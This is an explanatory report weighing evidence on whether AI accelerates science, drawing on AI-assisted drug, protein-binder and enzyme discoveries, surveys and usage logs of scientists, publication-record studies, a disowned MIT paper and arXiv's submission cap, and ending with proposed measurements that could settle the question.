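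Five drugs are too few to compare an expert with a machine. If exactly two of the five worked, and the five were split at random into a group of three and a group of two, both successes would land in the group of three 30% of the time. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a 2025 article in New Scientist, quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics as saying that the drugs Co-Scientist identified were already well established as antifibrotic. The result is still useful to Peltz, since a good suggestion need not be original. Tests on cells cannot show whether the drugs help patients.

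The other famous case concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They concluded that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to get into new hosts. They had not published this when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days the system returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's explanation first. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

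The full answer was unpublished, but important parts of it had already been published. A 2023 paper from Penadés's group had shown that this family of DNA elements takes tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to that paper. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. The remaining step was to propose that the elements take tails from several viruses, and that each tail gives access to a different host. That step is much smaller than the one described in most retellings.

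Comparing two days with a decade is also misleading, because Penadés's team spent the decade proving the answer as well as thinking of it. Co-Scientist produced a ranked list, which was impressive because the team already knew which entry was right. A laboratory without that knowledge would have had to test the candidates, probably starting at the top. Even so, a system that reliably ranked the right answer first would save years, as Penadés thinks Co-Scientist would have done for him. Estimating Co-Scientist's reliability requires its results on every problem scientists have given it, including those where its first choice was wrong.

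### Protein binders with a full count

Anthropic has published a much more complete record for one task. A binder is a protein that attaches firmly to another protein, and many modern drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes how two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed small binders from scratch. The work ran as follows:

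1. Anthropic named 16 target proteins and gave Claude a long set of instructions, a library of papers and a budget for computing. From then on nobody took part in the design decisions.
2. For each target, Claude studied the biology, chose a patch of surface to aim at, and ran open-source programs that generate protein shapes and sequences.
3. It scored the candidates with co-folding models, which predict the structure of two molecules together. Anthropic had first tested this score on 3,532 earlier designs by other groups, 391 of which were known to bind.
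4. Claude improved the best candidates, ranked them, and delivered 30 for each target after a session of 24 or 48 hours.
5. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding, without knowing which model had designed a protein or how Claude had ranked it.

The campaigns produced 1,440 designs. One target clumped in the test and gave no usable result, which removed 120 designs. Of the remaining 1,320, 354 (27%) bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Among the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking was informative. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as the typical rate in protein design today.

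A recent open competition provides a closer comparison for the protein RBX1. Nine of the 245 entries (3.7%) bound to RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs (31%). Claude's best design also bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry when the same laboratory measured both on the same plate. However, the entrants used their own tools and budgets, so the comparison does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the design programs it ran or the computing it could use.

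None of Claude's 90 designs against maltose-binding protein bound to it. A known binder worked in the same test, so a faulty sample doesn't explain the failure. The protein has a smooth, hydrophilic surface with little for a binder to hold on to. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

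Binder design comes close to meeting all the conditions in the claim under test. The programs learned from the same public archive of structures as AlphaFold, and one can write down every possible protein sequence. A computer can score candidates, so the laboratory is needed only at the end. The computing budgets allowed $50,000 for each of two large campaigns and $10,000 for each of 19 smaller ones. The total was at most $290,000, or about $820 per confirmed binder, excluding the costs of running Claude and of the laboratory work.

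Shanehsazzadeh reports no laboratory-determined structure of any design, so nobody has confirmed that the binders attach where Claude designed them to. Anthropic adds that small binders of this kind are not a standard form of drug, and that even for standard forms, finding a tight binder is only an early step in developing a drug.

### An enzyme system whose function nobody knows

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. The company had given agents running Claude Mythos 5 a vague request to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner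 genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One report described what Anthropic calls array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system consists of the enzyme, which earlier studies had identified, a partner gene next to it, and an array of between 3 and 21 evenly spaced repeats. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system from which biologists built a gene-editing tool. CRISPR arrays encode RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

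Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the ART array. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they are unlikely to be an accident. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* reports that a biologist complained that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The complaint spread widely online, with support from the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. According to the article, narrowing such a large field still has some value.

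There is also a dispute about who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same patterns. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had used Claude heavily and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private account. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The Irish Times, also leads with this connection. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more earlier knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

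Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". It says its people wrote the first prompt and did the later laboratory work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence for this account. The session records show that Claude detected the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Anthropic did not reply to CNN's request for comment.

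The session records are good evidence that the agent noticed the repeats during the search. They are weaker evidence of why it was able to, since training on text about similar patterns could help a model notice a real one. Mestre's drafts, if he publishes them, would show whether he described the system earlier. Only Anthropic's records could show whether anything from his account reached the model, and nobody has produced evidence that it did.

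Recul also quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well under expert direction. He pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. His description may undervalue the grunt work. Yoon and colleagues explain that ordinary searches of these databases sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss unusual features that nobody thought to specify. Experts cannot read billions of entries to look for them, but the agents could. The agents had no score for "interesting" either, so a second agent reviewed each task and people read the final 19 reports.

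In all these cases, the test that candidates passed stops well short of the eventual use:

| Case | Proposed | Tested | Passed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | About 381,000 stable crystals | No systematic test | 736 matched crystals made independently | Whether people can make the rest, and what use they have |
| A-Lab | 58 compounds | 58 | 41 reported; no new materials, according to Leeman and colleagues | Whether any product is useful |
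| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 drugs | 3 | 2 | Effect in patients |
| Protein binders | 1,440 designs | 1,320 with usable results | 354 | Effect on the target, and safety |
| Enzyme system | 19 reports | 1 announced | The array produces short RNAs | What the system does |

### AI-designed drugs in patients

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for a first sign that the drug works, and phase 3 tests this in many more patients. The American trade association BIO (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, gives the average record for ordinary drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted results for drugs that AI had helped to discover in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

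| Phase | Average length | Ordinary drugs that advance | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few to count |

The phase 1 result is encouraging, but the count includes existing drugs for which AI suggested a new use, and those are more likely to be safe. AI should help most in phase 1, because chemists know a lot about what makes a molecule poisonous or hard to absorb and have large datasets on both. In phase 2, four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to tell whether AI is better at finding drugs that work. If AI raised success in phase 1 to 88% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs that go from a first trial to approval would rise from about 8% to 13%.

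Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is the clearest case of a drug for which AI suggested both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, by blocking an enzyme called TNIK. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate, and made fewer than 80 molecules in that time. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, who were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks.

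The trial mainly tested safety. The share of patients with side effects was similar in all the groups, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. Lung capacity normally declines in this disease, so a rise is a very good sign. But the groups were tiny, the two results' uncertainty ranges overlapped, and trials of the existing drugs for this disease measured lung capacity over a year.

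Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further: in December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that two phase 3 trials of the pill had met their main goals. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition, because its inventors at Nimbus Therapeutics relied largely on Schrödinger software that simulates the physics of molecules, supplemented with machine learning. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch.

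Other candidates have failed. A skin cream from BenevolentAI did no better than a placebo against eczema in a phase 2 trial in 2023. Recursion chose an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans, a proxy for better health, looked promising after a year in phase 2. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

Trials like these provide very little feedback for training. A phase 2 trial takes years and produces one yes-or-no result, and a negative result alone does not show whether the target was wrong, the dose was too low or the patients were too ill to benefit. A company running 20 such trials at once would get five or six results a year, so it would need roughly 360 years to collect 2,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons. Predicting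 trial results is quite different from their task, so this gives only a sense of scale. A developer could also train on blood tests, scans and records from individual patients, which contain much more information than the final result, but these data can mislead, as REC-994's scans did.

Designing a drug faster does not shorten its clinical trials. An ordinary drug takes an average of 10.5 years to go from its first trial to approval, according to BIO. Anthropic attributes many of the delays in drug development to policy and operations.

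### What published papers leave out

A model that learns chemistry or biology from papers learns from a selective record. Bisht and colleagues describe two large gaps in it, one of which is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people rarely write down. A chemist may know which supplier's reagent behaves oddly, or which published recipe works only with an unpublished adjustment. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, some reported conductivities come from the shape of the sample rather than the material, and an experienced researcher can often tell because the curve looks wrong. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, Bisht and colleagues think people cannot fully put such knowledge into words.

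Some tacit knowledge can be written down when someone has a reason to make the effort. The instructions for Claude's binder campaigns were about 16,000 words long. About a third covered the science and the tools, and the rest covered things such as how to pace a budget, supervise other agents and check results before reporting them. Anthropic revised the latter part over a series of test campaigns until it worked. Google DeepMind describes "skills", short text files in which scientists record how they carry out a task so that an agent can follow it. Both examples concern work at a computer. Knowing how hard to press a powder, or when a cell culture looks unhealthy, will probably be harder to write down.

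Papers also mostly leave out failed attempts. Several laboratories may have tried the same family of electrolytes and given up on it without publishing the result, so the literature would contain no evidence to steer a model away from it. Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of language models in simulated discovery. The models could extend known results, but they consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

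In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model to predict whether a recipe for heating metal salts with organic molecules would yield crystals. They used about 4,000 attempts recorded in their group's old notebooks at Haverford College, including many that had produced nothing useful, and added calculated properties of the ingredients. They then tried recipes for new compounds, some chosen by the model and others by experienced chemists. The model's recipes worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' recipes.

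The difference is modest and comes from one kind of crystal in one laboratory, but the model needed only four thousand records, which is a tiny dataset for machine learning. Those records came from notebooks that nobody outside the group would have read. The researchers also extracted rules from the model that chemists could follow, so people could learn from the failures too.

Recording failures does not help much if people chose the experiments badly. Jia and colleagues (2019) found in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* that chemists repeatedly use a few popular ingredients and conditions, and that these work no better than the rest. Models trained on a small set of randomly chosen experiments made better predictions than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

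Researchers have since made several attempts to keep fuller records. The Open Reaction Database, launched in 2021, gives chemists a common format for entering failed reactions as easily as successful ones. However, most of its roughly two million reactions come from patents, which mainly describe what worked. Protein designers have recorded their failures more fully. The two largest public collections hold about 5,700 tested designs, of which around 770 bind, and Anthropic has released its 966 failures along with its 354 successes. Testing binders is cheap and uniform, and the design competitions publish all their results, so failures get recorded without extra work.

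Bisht and colleagues propose a central register in which researchers would enter every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. This resembles the American law that has required companies to register most drug trials since 2007. A register would not record tacit knowledge, and nobody could force a private company to list its ideas. But it would show how many hypotheses AI had generated in total, not just the successful ones, and most of the cases here lack that figure.

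### What automated laboratories can do

An automated laboratory records failed experiments as well as successful ones, because its robots log every step. These records of failures may prove as valuable as the laboratory's speed. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and kept a complete record of ingredients, temperatures and results for each. In the protein project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, robots handled tens of thousands of mixtures in six months.

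Automated laboratories work best when the experiment follows the same form each time, such as mixing liquids in small wells or heating powders. Scientists don't need to own one, since companies such as Adaptyv Bio, one of the two that tested Claude's binders, offer them as a service. Adaptyv Bio describes the goal as a loop in which an AI system designs molecules, sends them for testing and learns from the measurements. In the binder campaigns, Claude spent a day or two on the designs and the laboratories then took weeks, but Claude did not receive the results for a second attempt.

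AI can also speed up the analysis of results. In a test with a single sample, Claude Opus 5 analysed the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what they have made. It took 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for such a spectrum, so nearly all of the four days must have gone on waiting and other steps. Reorganising the laboratory's work would remove much of that delay, with or without AI.

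Cost is the main obstacle to building more automated laboratories. Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million automated laboratory in 2021, and the Canadian government gave the University of Toronto 200 million Canadian dollars in 2023 for research on self-driving laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network, according to Google DeepMind. If a $40 million laboratory ran 100 experiments a day for ten years, construction alone would add about $110 to the cost of each experiment. At ten experiments a day, it would add about $1,100. Staff, materials and repairs would add more. Automated laboratories therefore make most sense in fields with thousands of similar experiments to run.

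Google DeepMind, which is building automated laboratories, describes them as expensive, at an early stage and suitable only for some fields. The company also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist in ordinary laboratories. Robots can keep working when nobody is at the bench, but they cannot make cells divide faster or shorten a reaction that takes a week.

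## Publication records, usage logs and surveys of scientists

Case reports leave out scientists whose work with AI attracted no attention. Surveys, usage logs and publication records include them, so they can show how widely AI has spread and whether it has changed how scientists work. They are much weaker evidence of whether scientists now discover more, because they record opinions, requests and papers rather than discoveries.

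### What scientists report

The broadest study so far is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech released in September. It combines a survey of 637 scientists, a sample of about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. The conversations came from all kinds of users. Software discarded the private and educational ones, kept those linked to the occupations in which most research happens, and then picked out the scientific work.

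Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. They say it saves them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they spend most of that time on research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would then do the same work in about 38, a gain of roughly 18% in output per hour.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The estimates of time saved may also be wrong, since the programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

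About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Amdahl's law predicts this kind of shift when only the early stages speed up. But neither group was a majority, and a growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. It may only mean that ideas have become easier to generate, and a laboratory that can rank its ideas well benefits from having more to choose from. The scientists also reported a move towards safer questions, which is harder to see as an improvement.

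The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have drawn in too many frequent users of AI. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that all of the scientists work in the United States or Britain. Of the study's 18 authors, 15 list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer, and Google sells the models in question. The findings about bottlenecks are less favourable to the models, but Google DeepMind also builds automated laboratories, and a shortage of experiments is a good argument for such laboratories.

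### What they ask AI to do

Usage logs do not depend on anyone's memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked the model to propose a direction when they were looking for one, but when choosing a specific research question they usually brought their own and asked the model to refine or assess it. They followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request called for more expertise.

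Scientists most often use AI for tasks where training text is plentiful and they can judge the answer by reading it. Anthropic found a similar pattern in 207,049 research sessions with Claude (*How scientists use Claude*, 2026). According to Business Science Daily, scientists used the model most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

This fits the claim being tested but supports it only weakly. People give a tool the jobs it does well, so the logs contain little evidence of how it would do on other jobs.

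### Forty-one million papers

Publication records predate chatbots by decades. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics to study people who use AI rather than those who develop it.

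Researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to identify AI-assisted research among 41 million papers from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight journals and conferences devoted to AI. They then used the model to find other venues that mostly publish AI-assisted research, and trained it again on papers from those venues. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper, and agreed almost perfectly. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds.

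The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Because this share is so small, even a low false-positive rate could account for many of the flagged papers. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in a thousand, about 41,000 of those it flagged would be errors.

The study also defines "AI" broadly. The most common methods include support vector machines (which sort data into classes), neural networks that analyse images, and principal component analysis (a statistical technique from 1901). A biologist who used ChatGPT to write all her code but did not mention it in the abstract counts as a non-user. The study is therefore mainly about machine learning as a research method, and its results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary.

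### Do the users publish more because of AI?

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use it become project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Crediting AI with all of these large differences would be a mistake.

Scientists who use AI can publish more than others for reasons other than AI itself. Well-funded groups with good data and many collaborators are more likely to take up AI, and would publish more anyway. The way users are counted can also create a gap. When comparing careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI-assisted paper as an AI scientist. Suppose that AI had no effect on productivity, and that every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 100 papers would then have a 53% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with five papers a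 4% chance. Users would look far more productive because people who publish more have more chances to be counted as users.

The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and they take this as a sign that AI itself contributes. The comparison accounts for differences visible early on, but not for a big grant or an unusually good dataset that arrives later and raises both AI use and output. The researchers accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

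Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Claude Code. In March the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher. This is the usual gap between users and non-users, but for papers it disappears when access to the tool is randomly assigned.

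That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 3.02, but it does not show that coding agents have no effect on output. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the two groups differed less in practice than they were designed to. AI use for data analysis was 42% with free access and 35% without, a difference small enough to make any effect on papers hard to detect.

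### Crowding where the data are

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of subjects that AI papers cover. They used a second language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how far each batch spread, which they call its knowledge extent. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

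The researchers found that AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. People often take this to mean that AI has shrunk the range of topics in science by that much, and the paper's abstract puts it much that way. But AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63% unless they also changed what everyone else works on. Part of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, since two abstracts that both describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about glaciers and the other about kidneys.

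Hao and colleagues examined why scientists use AI on some topics and not others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost no effect, but the availability of data appeared to be a major factor. They worry that science will move away from questions for which data are necessarily scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes the same pattern among successful uses of AI, with the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already have strong data infrastructure.

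This evidence is better than a collection of famous cases because it comes from hundreds of thousands of ordinary papers. It supports the part of the claim about data but is much less informative about checkers or search spaces. A correlation with data could also partly reflect other things data-rich fields share, such as money or a habit of computing.

The crowding may also affect follow-up research. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe a star-shaped pattern, in which many groups connect to one popular result but few connect to each other. This can mean that groups are duplicating work, or that they are replicating results, which most fields need more of.

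### Papers as a measure

Language models also help people write papers, but a search for AI methods would miss most of this use. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of machine-written prose in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Once authors appeared to have adopted a language model, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was over 50% on the servers for biology and for social science.

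The same study suggests that these papers are harder to judge. Complex prose was associated with a better chance of journal publication among papers that people wrote unaided, but a worse chance among papers with machine-written prose. Editors and readers had been using good writing as a rough proxy for careful work, which stopped being reliable once anyone could produce good writing effortlessly with AI.

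arXiv's own totals show how quickly papers are multiplying. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Over those last two years, submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold. Moderators were seeing more thin papers, and more of what the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), reporting arXiv's complaints, explains as "salami papers", single studies that authors have sliced into several.

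On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited every submitter to two submissions a month while it decides what to do about AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit. The physics and astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns submitting papers, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors.

Other archives have had the same trouble. Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, writes that the social science archive turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to reduce its moderators' workload.

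It is hard to tell from these totals whether scientists discovered twice as much in 2026 as in 2024, because the totals contain good and bad papers in unknown proportions. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes matters worse. She argues that someone whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two results a month to report, and that the record now depends on how much time the moderators have. She has a point, at least about measurement, because from October 2026 the count partly reflects arXiv's own rule.

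Paper counts were already a poor measure before LLMs, as Bresnahan (2026) notes in *LLMs and the work of science*. Scientists seem to separate quantity from quality. A 2025 survey described in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, found that 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work.

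### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to provide far better evidence than the sources above. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given its 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool for designing new compounds, introducing it to teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and the company filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes.

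This was the evidence the subject had lacked, a randomised experiment in a working laboratory that measured more than the number of papers. Newspapers covered it widely, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering the paper, to withdraw it. By then the author had left the university. MIT did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

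Several popular claims had rested largely on this paper. The best known was that AI had already been shown to speed up discovery in an industrial laboratory by nearly half. Another was that AI helps the best scientists most, because they can tell which of its suggestions are worth testing. The paper had reported that the top researchers' output almost doubled while the bottom third gained little. It had also reported that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less once AI took over the inventive part.

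Any of these could still be true. The second is quite plausible, because so much depends on ranking candidates well, but it is now an argument without supporting data. Separate studies found the opposite pattern in customer support, where the weakest workers gained most, and those findings are unaffected. Anthropic's trial with social scientists can't replace the missing data, because their experiments with data don't involve synthesizing materials.

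### Could AI slow science down?

The number of papers and scientists had been growing for decades before language models, but progress did not keep pace. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress per researcher can slow as the amount of research grows, a tool that mainly produces more research may not help much.

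In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth borrows a comparison with a motorway, where extra lanes don't help if a tollbooth is causing the queue. In science, the tollbooth could be peer review, funding, or the wait for an experiment.

On its own, this argument implies only that AI won't speed up science. Science would slow down only if the extra papers made good ones harder to find. Suppose the referees in a field can read 100 papers a year carefully, and authors submit 100, of which 30 are worth building on. The field finds all 30. Now suppose AI raises submissions to 200 and the number of worthwhile papers to 40, and the referees have no way of telling which to read first. On average they find 20 of the 40, a third fewer than before.

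There is some evidence that crowding has this effect. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of citations goes to work that is already famous, and new papers are less likely ever to become famous. They suggest that readers with too many papers to follow rely on well-known work. Their data predate the current surge in papers, so they show how a slowdown could happen but not that AI has caused one.

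AI could add to the problem by narrowing the range of research, if it draws people towards subjects with plenty of data and preference training makes its suggestions less varied. A shortage of junior scientists could also add to it. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. If software takes over the tasks that teach beginners to spot a bad measurement, fewer people may be able to check its work in twenty years. That is speculation, and the junior scientists who did use AI were more likely than others to go on to lead projects.

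The referee example also shows where the slowdown argument is weakest. If a quick first screen put 32 of the 40 worthwhile papers into the pile that the referees read, the field would be slightly better off. AI can help to build such a screen. In the trial with 936 agents, running the code exposed faults that agents reading only the text had missed. This works for research done on a computer, but running code would not reveal a faulty cell culture.

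### The case for a coming acceleration

People who expect AI to speed up science can fairly object that the publication records are out of date. Most of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied appeared before agents could do much research, and a project started today may take years to be published. Anthropic's trial is consistent with this delay, because the extra projects came first and the papers may follow. The major proofs of 2026 all appeared in the second half of the year, too late for any study of publication records to include them.

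New technologies have been slow to show up in statistics before. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), describes how factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt the factories so that each machine had its own motor. Laboratories may likewise need to be rebuilt to test a large supply of hypotheses, and a growing backlog of untested ones gives funders a reason to pay for the rebuilding. Google DeepMind calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question now facing them.

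Anthropic's scenarios for the possible gain from AI range from about twice the present scientific output in computational areas, with current technology, to as much as 16 times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), which adds that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold gain would require machines to take over the work that now fills about 94% of research time, even if they did it instantly. That is conceivable in mathematics, but a field that has to wait for mice to grow old would need to give up most of its mouse experiments.

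Scientists' forecasts are more optimistic. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users on its academic plan to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that only 250 people answered and that the question measured expectations rather than outcomes. The 97.6% would also include anyone who expected AI to save only a month in ten years.

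### Measurements that could settle it

The two sides agree that output will rise, so counting papers, projects or hypotheses cannot decide between them. These measurements could:

| Measurement | If AI is speeding up discovery | If AI mainly adds papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new findings, sampled at random, that independent laboratories can repeat | Steady or rising as output grows | Falling |
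| Time from recording a hypothesis to a decisive test | Shorter | Longer, as the queue grows |
| Progress on a target outside the literature, such as the best confirmed conductivity of a stable battery electrolyte, per dollar spent | Faster than the earlier trend | On the earlier trend or below it |
| Range of topics across a whole field, with AI papers and others counted together | Steady or wider | Narrower |
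| Confirmed results from scientists who received AI at random, after several years | More than in the control group | About the same, despite more projects |

Most of these need records that hardly anyone keeps. Bisht and colleagues propose a register of AI-generated hypotheses, which would supply the starting dates for the second row. For the first row, a funder would have to pay laboratories to repeat other people's work, including unexciting results. Replication is also slow and expensive in fields where experiments are slow and expensive.

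A cheaper first step would be to test a random sample of the ideas in a laboratory's backlog, such as ten out of 200. If many of the ten worked, a shortage of bench space would be delaying discoveries, and more laboratories would be a good investment. If almost none did, the problem would be the ideas themselves.

If data, feedback and search spaces limit what AI can automate, progress should speed up first in mathematics and software, then in fields with fast automated experiments, and last in fields where a test takes years. If the number of papers instead rose equally in all fields, and confirmed results did not follow this order, that would suggest AI is mostly helping people write.

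The randomised comparison is the most convincing of the five but also the most at risk, because it needs a control group that works without AI. In a trial lasting several years, that group would have to go without AI the whole time, and METR has already found it hard to persuade programmers to do so for a single task. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's survey, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.
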